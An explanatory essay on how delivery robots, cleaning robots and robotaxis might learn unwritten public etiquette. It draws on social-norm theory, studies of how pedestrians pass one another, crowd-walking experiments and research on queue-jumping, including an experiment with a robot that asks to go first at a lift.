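# How autonomous machines can learn the unwritten etiquette of public space

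## What is unwritten etiquette, and which machines now have to deal with it?

The unwritten etiquette of public space consists of the mostly unstated rules about who steps aside, who waits and who goes first when strangers share sidewalks, doorways, queues and street crossings. People learn these rules as children, or after moving to a new country, and rarely have to put them into words. Delivery robots, cleaning robots and driverless cars now move through the same places, and their makers have to work out what the rules are and how a machine could follow them.

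Two strangers reach a doorway at the same moment from opposite sides. One slows down, holds the door or tips her head, and the other goes through and mutters thanks. The exchange takes perhaps two seconds. Building codes regulate the doorway's width and criminal law forbids shoving, but no statute determines who goes first. That probably depends on who is carrying a box, who is frail, who is on the way out and whose hand is already on the door. A person who misjudges this will get a dirty look at most.

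### Norms, conventions and laws

A *social norm* is a shared expectation about how people should act in a situation, upheld by approval and disapproval rather than by law. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines the term precisely in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her 2006 book *The Grammar of Society*. By her definition, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it applies to a certain kind of situation and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people must also believe that others might reward or punish them.

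So the preference is conditional, and someone who waits for passengers to get off a train before boarding may well stop waiting once everybody else pushes in. Bicchieri uses game theory to show why, and her numbers can be applied to this example. If two passengers both wait, each gets 3. If both push, each gets 1. If only one pushes, that passenger gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each passenger does better by pushing, whatever the other does, so two purely selfish passengers both push and get 1 each.

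People who follow the norm rank the outcomes differently. Their first choice is that both wait, followed by both pushing, then pushing past someone who waits, and finally waiting while the other pushes. With these preferences, each person does best by doing what the other does, so either waiting or pushing can sustain itself. Which one the passengers get depends on what they expect of each other. According to Bicchieri, laboratory games of this type support this, since cooperation starts high and drops steeply as soon as some players defect.

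This matters even if a robot has no beliefs, because the people around it have expectations of it. Whether they wait for the robot may depend on whether they think it would wait for them.

Psychologists also distinguish the *descriptive norm*, what people usually do, from the *injunctive norm*, what people think one ought to do. The two can differ. On a busy sidewalk, most people may look at their phones while they walk, even though most of them may think one ought to look up. Bicchieri uses "descriptive norm" more narrowly, for patterns that people follow because they see others follow them. The broad sense is the useful one for machines, since a camera records what people do regardless of their reasons.

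A *convention* is a regularity that each person follows because the others do, where another regularity would have served as well. Passing on the right is the standard example. Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACME*, a dataset of robots moving among pedestrians, that pedestrians prefer the right side of a walkway in the United States, Spain and Germany and the left in Singapore, Japan and India. The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic definition of a convention in 1969. Under his definition, nearly everyone conforms to the regularity and expects nearly everyone else to, and people have roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes. Given that nearly everyone conforms, each person prefers that any one more person does too, and each would have had the same preference about some alternative regularity if nearly everyone had been following that instead. All of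 this must be common knowledge in the group.

Unlike at the train door, nobody gains by cheating. Two walkers approaching each other get past if both keep right or both keep left. If one keeps right and the other keeps left, they block each other. Lewis's walkers have a coordination problem but no conflict of interest. This should make conventions easier for a machine to get right, because it only needs to know the local side and stick to it.

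Bicchieri (2014) explains in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* that a legal rule, such as the duty to stop at a red light, is explicit and mandatory, and that the state specifies whom it binds, when it applies and what the penalty is. Social norms have no such text and usually no known date of origin, and people who break them face penalties ranging from gossip and ridicule to ostracism.

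These categories overlap in practice. Bicchieri gives the example of traffic. The rule about which side of the road to drive on began as a way to coordinate drivers, but anyone who ignores it endangers other people, so they blame the driver as well as the choice of lane, and the state adds a fine. Personal distance has changed in a partly similar way, without state enforcement. The accepted distance differs between cultures, but within each culture a person who stands too close seems hostile.

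Two of Bicchieri's observations bear on whether a machine could learn this etiquette. First, she argues that people mostly comply automatically. The situation cues a default rule from memory, and they notice the rule only when somebody breaks it. An engineer therefore cannot learn the rules just by interviewing pedestrians. Second, some norms forbid an act, such as staring at a passer-by or touching a person one hardly knows. When such a norm works, the act does not happen, and an onlooker cannot tell whether people are holding back or had no reason to do it. Foreigners learn these norms slowly and by making mistakes. Recordings of well-behaved crowds, however long, do not show whether people are holding back either.

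The sociologist Erving Goffman (1922–1982) made unwritten etiquette a subject of study in its own right. He used the term *interaction order* for the organised conduct of people in one another's presence, and he thought researchers could describe its structure much as they described that of families or markets. He studied glances, greetings, and the way strangers on a street briefly notice each other and then look away, which many of his colleagues considered too trivial for serious work. His descriptions of this behaviour come close to specifying what a sidewalk robot lacks.

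### The machines

A *delivery robot* is a small wheeled vehicle that carries goods along sidewalks, mostly by itself and with remote human help. Starship Technologies, one of the main operators, had more than 3,000 of them at about 300 locations in eight countries in spring 2026, according to its press release *autonomous delivery moves into the mainstream* (2026). By then, its robots had made ten million deliveries and about 200 million road crossings, or roughly twenty crossings per delivery. These are the company's own promotional figures, but even a much lower number of crossings would mean many encounters with drivers and pedestrians.

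Other fleets are smaller and have grown fast. Serve Robotics (2026) reported 792 robots active on an average day in the second quarter of 2026, up from 160 a year earlier but down slightly from 812 in the first quarter. In Arlington, Virginia, Avride began delivering Uber Eats orders by robot around June 2026 and had added more robots by September, but it would not give a number, according to ARLnow's *Delivery robots’ presence expands in Arlington amid regionwide shift* (2026).

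Cleaning robots scrub or sweep floors in places such as stations, airports and shops. They have to cover the whole floor, including the patch where somebody is standing. This makes their paths harder for pedestrians to guess than those of delivery robots, which are on their way somewhere, like most of the people around them.

A *robotaxi* is a driverless car that carries paying passengers. The leading operator in the United States is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By 20 October it was operating about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). The news outlet Semafor, citing unnamed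 sources, reported that the company wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (cited in Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

The most detailed numbers come from California, where operators report to the state's Public Utilities Commission. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) covers the filing for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week, which was about 50% more than in September 2025. Its cars drove 33.3 million miles over the quarter, 47.9% of them without a rider.

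On nearly half of the distance, the only people who had to deal with the car were outside it. They were *bystanders*, people who meet a machine in public without having chosen to use it. Unlike a passenger, a cyclist at a junction hasn't agreed to the company's terms and can't give the ride a bad rating.

### How a machine chooses its next move

Sidewalk robots and robotaxis differ in speed, weight and sensors, but both are commonly designed to repeat the same loop many times a second.

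1. *Sense.* Cameras, laser scanners and other sensors pick up the surroundings, and software turns the signals into a list of things with positions and speeds: a wall, a parked van, a woman walking this way.
2. *Predict.* The software estimates where each person or vehicle will be over the next few seconds.
3. *Plan.* It compares possible movements and selects one.
4. *Act.* It sends commands to the motors, steering and brakes, and the loop starts again with fresh measurements.

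Engineers mostly add etiquette at the planning step, traditionally through a *cost function*, a formula that gives each possible movement a penalty so that the planner can choose the one with the lowest penalty. Suppose an engineer sets a penalty of one point for every second of delay and five points for passing within a metre of a person. A robot comes up behind two people who are chatting on a narrow sidewalk. Squeezing past them would add five points, so the robot waits if a gap will open in three seconds but squeezes past if the gap will take eight. Any politeness this robot has comes from the ratio between the two penalties, which the engineer had to choose.

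Prediction is a subtler difficulty, because the woman at the doorway and the robot each act according to what the other does. Marpally and colleagues recount that early planners ignored this and treated people as obstacles that do not react, while others assumed that pedestrians would keep walking at a constant speed. At the doorway, a constant-speed forecast has the woman and the robot arriving together, so the robot stops. The woman politely stops too, and both wait. Software that works out both sides' choices jointly would avoid this, but the computation soon becomes intractable, which Marpally and colleagues list among the field's core problems.

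Machine learning has spread through this loop unevenly. Trained neural networks commonly do the sensing and, at least in research, much of the prediction. Motor control remains largely conventional engineering. Designs differ most in planning. Many systems still feed learned predictions into a planner that compares options using penalties engineers chose. Others replace the planner with a learned *policy*, a rule (often a trained neural network) for turning what the machine senses into an action. Some newer research systems use one large model for most of the steps from camera image to movement.

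A policy can learn how to behave from *demonstrations*, which are recordings of a person or of a machine steered by a person. Marpally and colleagues collected 29.35 hours of recordings from robots steered by people, at eight sites in five countries. The operators sought out crowds, blind corners and narrow corridors, because a recording of a robot alone in an empty hall contains no examples of etiquette.

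The other main source is *reinforcement learning*, training by trial and error in which a reward signal scores the machine's behaviour. Trial and error among real pedestrians would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so researchers have often used simulated crowds of simplified people. Unless somebody programs these simulated people to take offence, the reward signal will not reflect whether the machine's behaviour is offensive.

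Marpally and colleagues contrast roads with walkways. Driverless cars can follow lane markings, traffic lights and right-of-way laws, while a robot in a corridor has to rely on implicit guidelines about how close is too close and how to yield in a tight spot. (*Yielding* means letting another road or sidewalk user go first, in a way they can recognise.) The contrast holds only up to a point. A robotaxi can obey every marking and still have to get past a double-parked truck while the oncoming driver waves it through. In that situation, it has little more guidance than the robot in the corridor.

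When the software cannot choose a movement, remote staff look at the scene through the machine's cameras. Depending on the company and the case, they may answer a question about what is in the way, suggest a route or steer the machine themselves. According to Hubbard's figures, Waymo's remote team helped its cars at 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides or one for every 200 miles. Retail Tech Innovation Hub's *Starship Technologies lays claim to ten million autonomous deliveries* says that Starship's robots make more than 125,000 road crossings a day "without active human supervision". Neither number measures etiquette, because a car can be rude without needing help, and it may stop for help because of a blocked lane that would have held up any driver.

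Suppose a delivery robot and a man with a stroller are on opposite sides of the doorway. The robot can mishandle the encounter in three ways. It may fail to *recognise the norm* that the man should go first. It may recognise the norm but fail to *act on the norm*, entering the gap because its planner penalises delay too heavily or its brakes respond too late. Or it may stop in good time, half a metre from the door frame, but fail to *make the action readable*. The robot has yielded by its own criteria, but the man cannot tell whether it is letting him through, has broken down or is about to start moving, so he hesitates and stays where he is.

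Different tests detect different failures. A multiple-choice questionnaire about described scenes, given to a language model, measures only recognition. A simulation that counts collisions and close passes measures action but not readability, because its simulated pedestrians never get confused. Measuring readability requires real bystanders and someone to watch what they do when the robot stops.

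## How do strangers on foot pass one another without colliding?

Two strangers walking towards each other on a sidewalk usually pass without touching or speaking, and often don't remember doing anything to avoid a collision. Erving Goffman analyzed this encounter in two books, *Behavior in Public Places* (1963) and *Relations in Public* (1971). He relied on observation, mostly on American streets, and counted almost nothing. Later researchers have measured some of the steps he described, and ethnomethodologists, a school of sociologists, have disputed his explanation of why those steps work.

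### The encounter, step by step

Goffman called a pedestrian a *vehicular unit*, meaning a shell controlled by a human pilot. Ships and cars have thick shells, while a pedestrian's is just clothes and skin. Pedestrians can twist, duck and turn sharply, so they can avoid a collision in the last fraction of a second, and they seldom get hurt if they do bump into each other. Drivers can't count on either of these, which is why the rules for people on foot can be much vaguer than traffic law.

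The encounter begins with *scanning*. According to Goffman, a walker briefly checks people who come within three or four sidewalk squares. If a square is 1.5 metres long, that is 4.5 to 6 metres, which two people walking towards each other at 1.3 metres per second close in about two seconds. The area a walker checks is a long oval, narrow at the sides, whose size changes with the density of the crowd. Walkers don't check people hidden behind somebody else, so in dense traffic a stranger can be very near and still get no attention. Checking early also protects the walker's pride, because from several metres away a small change of angle is enough to avoid a collision without anybody seeming to give way.

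Walkers signal their own course while checking other people's. Goffman used the term *body gloss* for movements of the whole body that make a person's situation readable. Pedestrians hold themselves so that others can see their direction, their speed and how firmly they intend to keep to both. They then stick to the course they have shown, which makes them predictable.

Strangers next practise *civil inattention*, glancing briefly to acknowledge each other, then looking away to show no special interest. Goffman described two people eyeing each other until they are about eight feet (2.4 metres) apart, using gestures to divide up the sidewalk, and then lowering their eyes as they pass, in "a kind of dimming of lights". At an ordinary pace, they meet a little less than a second later. Hirschauer, in *On Doing Being a Stranger* (2005), calls civil inattention "disinterestedness without disregard".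 Staring breaks the rule, and so does pointedly ignoring someone.

In Goffman's account, walkers need to do more only if they are on a collision course or one of them can't tell where the other is going. One walker can then wait until the other is looking and conspicuously hold a course. A more careful walker also makes sure that the other has seen this, by meeting their eyes or noting where they are looking. As a last resort, one signals a proposal and the other signals agreement. Goffman noticed that people usually accept a proposal that slightly favours them.

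In *Civil inattention* (2023), a University of Helsinki study, a woman with a hidden camera on her chest walked a fixed route through a Finnish city centre, and researchers timed the looks she got in 100 randomly selected passings. When she wore ordinary clothes, 46 passers-by gave her one brief glance, 2 gave her two, and 3 looked at her for longer or from closer up than civil inattention allows. The other 49 did not look at her. The median brief glance lasted 0.06 seconds, far too short for two people to each realise that the other had noticed them.

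The researchers regard this as support for Goffman, and it does support him on manners, since staring was rare. But half of the passers-by never looked and still got past. Peripheral vision is apparently enough for steering, so glances can't be preventing most collisions. The true share who never look may be higher, because the researchers left out phone users and places too crowded to film well.

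Passersby are also less likely to extend this courtesy to someone who looks unusual. When the same woman wore a large sun hat and dark glasses, people looked at her in a way that went beyond civil inattention in 45 of 100 passings. When she wore a niqab, they did so in 48, which was not a significant difference. A sidewalk robot is also an unusual sight, so a person who takes a long look at one may not want it to do anything.

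### Singles and withs

Goffman distinguished between a *single*, a person out alone, and a *with*, a group that others perceive as being together. A with steers as one unit. In *The practical organisation of space, interaction, and communication*, Smith (2017) describes a case from five hours of video at Seven Dials, a London junction without the usual lanes and signals. Two men cross side by side, one slightly in the lead while the other scans the side streets. When a van appears, one of them stops and the other adjusts his steps to stop in line with him. They do this in less than a second and set off together as soon as the van has passed. Software that forecast the two men's paths separately would miss that each man's stop depended on the other's.

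*The walking behaviour of pedestrian social groups* (Moussaïd, Perozo and colleagues, 2010) found that up to 70% of the pedestrians in a commercial street were walking in groups. A review, *Social groups in pedestrian crowds* (2021), warns against treating such figures as a general average, because the share varies strongly with the setting. A business district at eight in the morning presumably has far fewer groups than a shopping street on a Saturday.

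### Walking so that others can see what you are doing

Goffman's pedestrians know and follow certain rules, sometimes strategically. Harold Garfinkel (1917–2011), the founder of ethnomethodology, asked how people make ordinary activities recognisable to each other. His central term is *accountability*. An action is accountable if onlookers can see what the person is doing and why, so the term has little to do with blame here. A man who stops dead in the middle of a sidewalk blocks the people behind him and puzzles them. If he pats his pockets and turns round, they can see that he has forgotten something, and they walk around him.

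Garfinkel is best known for his *breaching experiments*, in which someone deliberately breaks an unspoken expectation to reveal it. In one, his students behaved like polite lodgers in their own family homes, and their relatives, bewildered or angry, demanded an explanation. In another, the experimenter played tic-tac-toe and moved the opponent's mark to a different square before making the next move, as if this were normal.

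An observer can detect even a norm that forbids something by recording how people react when someone breaks it. An angry reaction proves that people expected something, but it doesn't show how they meet that expectation the rest of the time.

In 1974 the ethnomethodologists Lincoln Ryave and James Schenkein published "Notes on the Art of Walking", a close study of pedestrians. They wrote of "doing" walking because, as Smith recounts in *Interaction in Public Places*, they thought people have to make even a plain walk recognisable to others. Two friends show that they are walking together by keeping the same pace and staying close, and they come back together after a lamp post separates them. A stranger who accidentally falls into step beside them will speed up or drop back to avoid looking like a third friend.

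Pedestrians do not cut through a group because they see it as one thing to go around. Once two walkers have made it visible that they are together, the gap between them stops looking like a free path. A rule against walking between two people who are holding hands would be useless to anyone who couldn't tell which people were together. Distance alone does not settle this. Two commuters whose sleeves touch on a platform can be strangers, and *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) notes that people see a parent and child as together even when the two are some way apart.

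John Lee and Rod Watson extended this from groups to crowds, using video from London and from the Belleville district of Paris. They observed that people heading the same way through a crowd follow one another in what they called *flow files*. Someone in a flow file has much less to work out, because the person in front deals with the oncoming walkers. Lee, Watson and Bernard (1992) add in *Regards et habitudes des passants* ("Glances and habits of passers-by") that most people keep to a shared standard pace, and that people can walk against the flow as long as they are the ones who make way. They also found that pickpockets take advantage of these regularities.

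### What the measurements show

*Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues, 2009) measured how strongly people prefer one side and how far ahead they react, which neither Goffman nor the ethnomethodologists had done. In a hospital corridor in Bordeaux, forty people aged 18 to 30 walked back and forth along a 7.88-metre stretch, 1.75 metres wide, while three cameras tracked their shoulders. They walked alone, then around someone standing in the middle, and then towards someone coming the other way. The researchers could subtract how people moved when alone to isolate the effect of the other person.

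When the other person was more than about 25 centimetres to the left or right of straight ahead, walkers kept their speed and only changed direction. They slowed markedly only when the other person was directly in front. This strip is called the *decision zone* because a walker there has to choose a side. People going around someone who stood still slightly preferred the right. The preference was significantly stronger when both people were walking.

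People's response to someone ahead fades gradually with distance, so the experiment gives no single distance at which they start to adjust. According to a formula the researchers fitted to the tracks, at the average walking speed of 1.29 metres per second, the response to a person standing straight ahead falls to roughly a third of its strength with every additional 1.25 metres. For an oncoming walker, the figure is about 2.2 metres. Either gap would close in a little under a second, so people seem to respond more to the time left before they would meet than to the distance between them.

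These figures agree fairly well with the estimates Goffman made by eye. His eight feet is close to the 2.2 metres, and at three or four sidewalk squares the formula gives a response of about 6% to 12% of full strength, which would fit the small, early corrections he described. But the corridor was under eight metres long and both walkers knew somebody was coming, so people on an open street may well react from farther away.

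*Go left or right?* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2019) tested which side people choose when many of them cross paths at once. At a university in Beijing, 64 participants, in groups of 8 to 64, stood around a circle with a radius of 5 or 10 metres and, on a signal, walked as fast as they could to the point opposite. Their shortest paths all crossed at the centre. In 68.75% of the 960 recorded crossings, the walker went around the centre on the right. Handedness, gender and height made no significant difference.

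Most participants in Beijing favored one side, some more strongly than others, but occasionally took the other. Only five went right every time, and only one went left every time. If everyone had had the same 68.75% chance of going right at each crossing, practically nobody would have been that consistent over about 15 crossings. In the smaller circle, people departed from their usual side more often as the crowd grew, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to people finding the right-hand side blocked.

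Evidence for the opposite preference is weaker. *Experimental study on the evading behavior of individual pedestrians* (2019) describes people walking around a box in a corridor in Japan. In each of four conditions, 17 to 20 out of 32 went left. If walkers had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 would still occur about one time in five. The box also couldn't move out of the way, and the Bordeaux result suggests that a preference would show up more clearly between two moving people.

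In all six countries that Marpally and colleagues listed, pedestrians favour the side on which cars drive. Moussaïd and colleagues attribute the preference to a convention that arose on its own, rather than to walkers copying drivers, because pedestrians have been observed keeping right in parts of Great Britain, where cars keep left. They also reject an explanation based on the asymmetry of the body. They argue that each person gains by adopting the majority's habit, so a small chance imbalance grows until children pick it up by imitation. In the Beijing data, walkers who took the majority side tended to get across more efficiently, which fits the claim that people gain by following the majority. Moussaïd and colleagues suggested testing the rest of their explanation on young children, or in crowded places without car traffic, but did not do so.

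### A fixed rule or continuous adjustment?

One explanation is that pedestrians keep order by following a rule, "keep right" or "keep left". The other is that they continuously adjust to one another, and the rule is only an observer's summary of the result. Lee and Watson held the second view, and called "keep to the right" a gloss, a short label for the many things people do together.

The Beijing percentages give a rough estimate of how much a preference for one side helps. Suppose two people meet head-on, and each goes right 68.75% of the time, regardless of what the other does. Both go right in 47% of meetings and both go left in 10%. In the remaining 43% they block each other, compared with 50% if each were equally likely to go left or right. A preference of this strength therefore prevents only a small share of the blocking, and since pedestrians rarely collide, they must resolve most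 of it by adjusting to each other.

The same arithmetic suggests why the preference in Bordeaux was stronger between two moving people. If pairs who block each other try again with the same odds until they succeed, 83% of all pairs eventually pass on the right, even though each person chooses right only 69% of the time. The exact figure means little, because real walkers respond to each other's first move instead of choosing afresh, but correcting mistakes turns a mild individual preference into a fairly regular custom. An observer who saw only the successful passings would overestimate how strongly each person prefers the right.

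Street observations are also evidence against a fixed rule about which side to walk on. Moussaïd and colleagues filmed 2,670 pedestrians in half an hour on a shopping street in Bordeaux. People walking in opposite directions had formed separate lanes, but in sparser two-way traffic they spread out almost evenly across the width and did not keep right when no one was coming toward them. Goffman, though he thought in terms of rules, recorded many exceptions on American sidewalks. The dividing line between the two streams shifted with rush-hour traffic, and people in a hurry walked along the curb in both directions. At crosswalks, crowds from opposite sides of the street spread across the full width and walked straight toward each other.

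Still, adjustment alone cannot explain why one side wins. People in Bordeaux and Tokyo presumably look ahead, show their course and correct it in much the same way, yet the usual side differs. They must bring some expectation to the encounter, and a local convention is the obvious candidate. The timing in Beijing points in this direction too, because most participants had chosen their side at the very start, before there was much to adjust to. (They also knew that the centre was about to fill up, which gave them a reason to decide early.)

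Ethnomethodologists rightly point out that a walker who knows to "keep right" must still work out when to start moving over, how far to move, what to do about a person who is going left, and that three people strolling side by side should be passed as a group. Smith concludes that such rules are built into the activity of walking and do not guide it from outside. This goes too far if it means that the rule has no effect of its own, since the differences between countries need explaining. The method also makes frequencies hard to estimate. Smith states that the cases from Seven Dials are not meant to represent what always happens there, so they can show that two men coordinated a stop but not how often such attempts fail.

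Keeping to the local side would prevent only some of a robot's conflicts with pedestrians. Among walkers like those in Beijing, a robot that always went right would be in the way of 31% of the people it met if they chose their side without regard to it, compared with 43% when two people choose independently. Avoiding the remaining conflicts depends on whether people can tell which side the robot has taken while they still have room to change course, which by Goffman's estimate means about two seconds before they meet. It also depends on whether the robot gives way when they haven't noticed.

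## What are the rules of a queue, and do they bind a robot?

Two people who meet on a sidewalk settle who gives way in a couple of seconds. People in a queue have to keep their order for minutes, or even overnight, although everyone except the person at the front would gain by moving up. Walkers who keep right have no similar reason to break their rule, so queueing depends much more on disapproval of those who do. Delivery robots encounter queues when they share a lift with the people in a building, and their makers have to decide whether the robot waits its turn, asks to go ahead or lets everyone else go first.

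### The rules and their exceptions

The legal scholar David Fagundes identifies four rules in *The Social Norms of Waiting in Line* (2017). People should form a line, not cut in, accept that whoever came first gets served first, and wait their turn. To follow these rules, people first have to recognize that a line exists. Five people scattered across a café floor may be a queue, and a newcomer has to work out where it ends from how they are standing. Some route planners can learn to join a line, but a cleaning robot has driven straight into a café queue.

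Many queues make exceptions for need. *Cutting in Line* (Allon and Hanany, 2012) describes travellers who ask to skip ahead at airport security because they are about to miss a flight, and a paediatrician in Haifa whose sign asked patients to let more urgent cases go first. In other queues, such as those for a new iPhone or a show with few tickets, people aggressively refuse all such requests. Everybody wants the same scarce thing for much the same reason, so a newcomer can hardly claim to need it more.

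People disagree about saving a place for a friend and about paying a stranger to stand in line. In both cases, somebody took the place at the right time and held it, but the person who uses it has not done the waiting. When a paid line-sitter swaps places with the client, the queue stays the same length, whereas a friend who joins the place-saver puts one more person ahead of everyone behind them.

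Long queues can develop their own rules for holding places. The psychologist Leon Mann studied overnight lines for football tickets in Melbourne in "Queue Culture" (1969). The people in these lines had informal rules about pushing in, keeping places and taking breaks. Someone could leave for a while and keep their place by leaving a box or a sleeping bag in it. So an object can hold a place for a person, at least among people who have spent the night together and know whose object it is. A robot waiting for a lift with somebody's lunch also holds a place for a person, but the people around it have probably never met the customer.

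### Who objects to a queue-jumper

In spring 1978, students of the psychologist Stanley Milgram cut into 129 queues in New York. Milgram and colleagues published the results in 1986 as *Response to Intrusion into Waiting Lines*. According to PsyBlog's *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?*, the intruder stepped between the third and fourth person, said "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here" in a neutral tone, and faced forward. The intruder left as soon as somebody objected, or after one minute.

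The experiment combined one or two intruders with zero, one or two *buffers*. A buffer was a team member who was already standing in line right behind the point of intrusion and did not react. Without buffers, people objected to a single intruder in 54% of the queues and to a pair in 91%. *Milgram’s Drawing Power of Crowds*, a book that reanalyses the experiment with material from Milgram's archive, reports 22 and 23 trials for these conditions, so the percentages correspond to 12 and 21 queues. A difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

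People also reacted more harshly to two intruders than to one. The person right behind a single intruder mostly protested in words, while the person behind two often used force as well. Across the whole experiment, though, people physically removed the intruder only about 10% of the time, according to PsyBlog.

Self-interest could explain the difference, since two intruders delay everyone behind them twice as long as one. Psychology in Action's *Milgram’s Other Work* adds that people behind the intruder protested more than people in front, who had lost nothing. But self-interest does not explain why buffers made objections rarer, since buffers did not shorten the delay for those further back. Jarrett (2008), in *What U2 fans think about queue jumpers*, similarly reports that people were far more likely to react to someone who pushed in directly in front of them than several places ahead.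 With two intruders and no buffers, the third person behind them reacted in only 2 of 22 queues. Milgram and colleagues concluded that "cost alone cannot account for all our results".

People seem to leave it to the person right behind the intruder to object. If that person stays quiet, those further back may take the intruder for a friend or think it is none of their business. A delivery robot in line could easily have the same effect as one of Milgram's buffers. If it silently lets someone in, everyone behind it loses time, and people who would otherwise have objected may take its silence as permission.

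Schmitt, Dubé and Leclerc tested in *Intrusions Into Waiting Lines* (1992) whether it matters why somebody cuts in. At a ticket counter in New York's Grand Central station, an intruder stepped in front of 120 people. Half the time, the intruder acted as a friend of the person just ahead, who was also part of the experiment. The researchers also varied whether the person they were observing was last in line or had two people behind, again members of the team. Each of the four combinations had 30 trials, and *Milgram’s Drawing Power of Crowds* gives the share of people who reacted:

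| | Nobody behind | Two people behind |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder gives no reason | 37% | 60% |
| Intruder acts as a friend | 10% | 13% |

The friend caused the same delay as the stranger but drew only about a quarter as many reactions. Most people let someone join the line if they seemed to have a reason for being there, even though place-saving is disputed. The effect of having people behind is less certain, because the difference between 18 out of 30 and 11 out of 30 could well be due to chance.

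People can also disapprove of an intrusion that doesn't delay them. Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008), in *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, presented line-cutting scenarios to fans of the rock band who were waiting overnight for good spots at a concert. As Jarrett reports, the fans were equally upset whether the intruder got in behind or in front of them. Milgram found that people in front of an intruder protest less, but his students recorded what people did, while the fans said how they felt about a described case. Many people probably disapprove without saying anything, so a robot's operator who counts only complaints would underestimate how many people the robot annoys.

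### Why strangers comply

Fagundes finds it puzzling that strangers keep order in a queue. Neighbours and colleagues can keep order without law because they will meet again, and can return favours, hold grudges and spread gossip. The people in a ticket line will mostly never see each other again, so cutting in carries little risk, and anyone who objects faces an unpleasant confrontation largely for the benefit of others.

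His answer is *strong reciprocity*. Many people cooperate as long as others do, and will make sacrifices to punish those who do not, even if they have nothing to gain from it later. This kind of cooperation is close to Bicchieri's conditional preference for following a norm. The willingness to punish explains why someone at Grand Central would confront a stranger who has delayed them by perhaps a minute.

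Allon and Hanany recount a field experiment that is also hard to explain by pure self-interest. The economist Felix Oberholzer-Gee (2006) had strangers offer people in a queue money to let them cut in. Most people agreed, and more did so when the offer was higher, but only a small minority took the money. They may have read a high offer as a sign that the stranger really was in a hurry.

Allon and Hanany ask how much of queueing a theory can explain without strong reciprocity. Customers in their model care only about their own waiting, and each minute is worse for them on visits when they are in a hurry. The others can find out whether a customer was really in a hurry only after that customer has left. A newcomer can join the end of the line or try to cut, and those already waiting can let the newcomer cut or refuse.

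If customers meet only once, each does best by refusing to let anyone cut in. Letting someone in means waiting longer, and the favour will never be returned. The only stable outcome is service in order of arrival, even if somebody really is about to miss a train.

Customers who keep coming back can do better. Suppose that a minute of waiting costs an urgent customer 5 and an ordinary customer 1, that one visit in five is urgent, and that cutting saves 10 minutes compared with joining the end. If everyone lets urgent customers cut, those customers wait 8 minutes less than they would in order of arrival, and ordinary customers wait 2 minutes more. The average wait stays the same, but the waiting shifts to people who mind it less. An average visit becomes cheaper by

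0.2 × 8 × 5 − 0.8 × 2 × 1 = 6.4.

An ordinary customer can still lie about being in a hurry and save 10 minutes, which are worth 10. What keeps customers honest is the threat that after a lie everybody will go back to refusing all requests, which costs the liar 6.4 on every later visit. If a customer gives each visit δ times the weight of the one before, where δ is between 0 and 1, these losses add up to 6.4 × δ/(1 − δ). Honesty pays if this is at least 10, so δ has to be about 0.61 or more. When all customers take equally long to serve on average, the general condition is

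δ/(1 − δ) ≥ [c/(C − c)] × [1/(p(1 − p))],

where C and c are the costs of a minute to an urgent and an ordinary customer, and p is the share of visits that are urgent. The number of minutes saved cancels out. The norm is easiest to sustain if urgent visits cost much more than ordinary ones and if about half of all visits are urgent. When they are very rare, customers seldom benefit from the exception, and when nearly everyone is in a hurry, going ahead of the others gains little.

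This version assumes that everyone learns about a lie. In a more realistic one, only the customer right behind the liar finds out. That customer starts cutting in and refusing others, those who encounter this behavior do the same, and the norm gradually breaks down. Too much patience also threatens the norm here, because a far-sighted customer who has noticed a lie would rather overlook it than help cause the norm's collapse. In one numerical example with ten customers, Allon and Hanany tried eleven values of δ between 0.1 and 0.99, and the norm survived only at 0.6.

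The model shows that selfish regulars could settle into either tolerating cutting or keeping strict order of arrival. Both are stable, so the model cannot predict which one a particular queue will have. It also assumes that people lose nothing by refusing an intruder. Strong reciprocity is the better explanation for people who dislike confrontations and will not meet again.

Residents and robots in an apartment building meet at the same lift every day, so the repeated version fits them better. Residents might let a robot with hot food go first because they will sometimes be waiting for dinner themselves, but those who never order anything would only lose time. The robot's operator would also have a reason to present every delivery as urgent, and the people at the lift could not easily check. Allon and Hanany show that regulars who are patient enough can also sustain compromises, such as letting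 urgent cases ahead only while the queue is short. A building could adopt the same rule for robots.

### A robot that asks to go first

In *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) tested what people do when a robot claims such an exception. They asked 335 online participants to imagine waiting for a lift in a high-rise with heavy shopping and little time. A video showed someone calling the lift, then a humanoid delivery robot about 1.6 metres tall arrived. The lift had room for only one of them. Participants chose who should go first, and if the robot took the lift, they had to wait 30 seconds at their screens.

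Participants had read that the robot was programmed either to be submissive and give people priority, or to be dominant and not always do so. In the first round, the robot said nothing. In the second, it either asked "Would you please let me go first?" or demanded "Let me go first!", and explained either way that it had to deliver the food before it got cold. After participants chose, the robot either waited or went in, sometimes against their choice.

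When the robot was silent, 34% to 48% of the participants in each group let it go first. When it spoke, more did:

| What participants had read | What the robot did after they chose | Polite request | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissive | Waited | 68% | 50% |
| Submissive | Went first | 62% | 56% |
| Dominant | Went first | 83% | 65% |

Everyone met the silent robot first, so part of the increase may be because they had already been through the situation once. Still, the increase was large in most groups, and a robot can easily ask.

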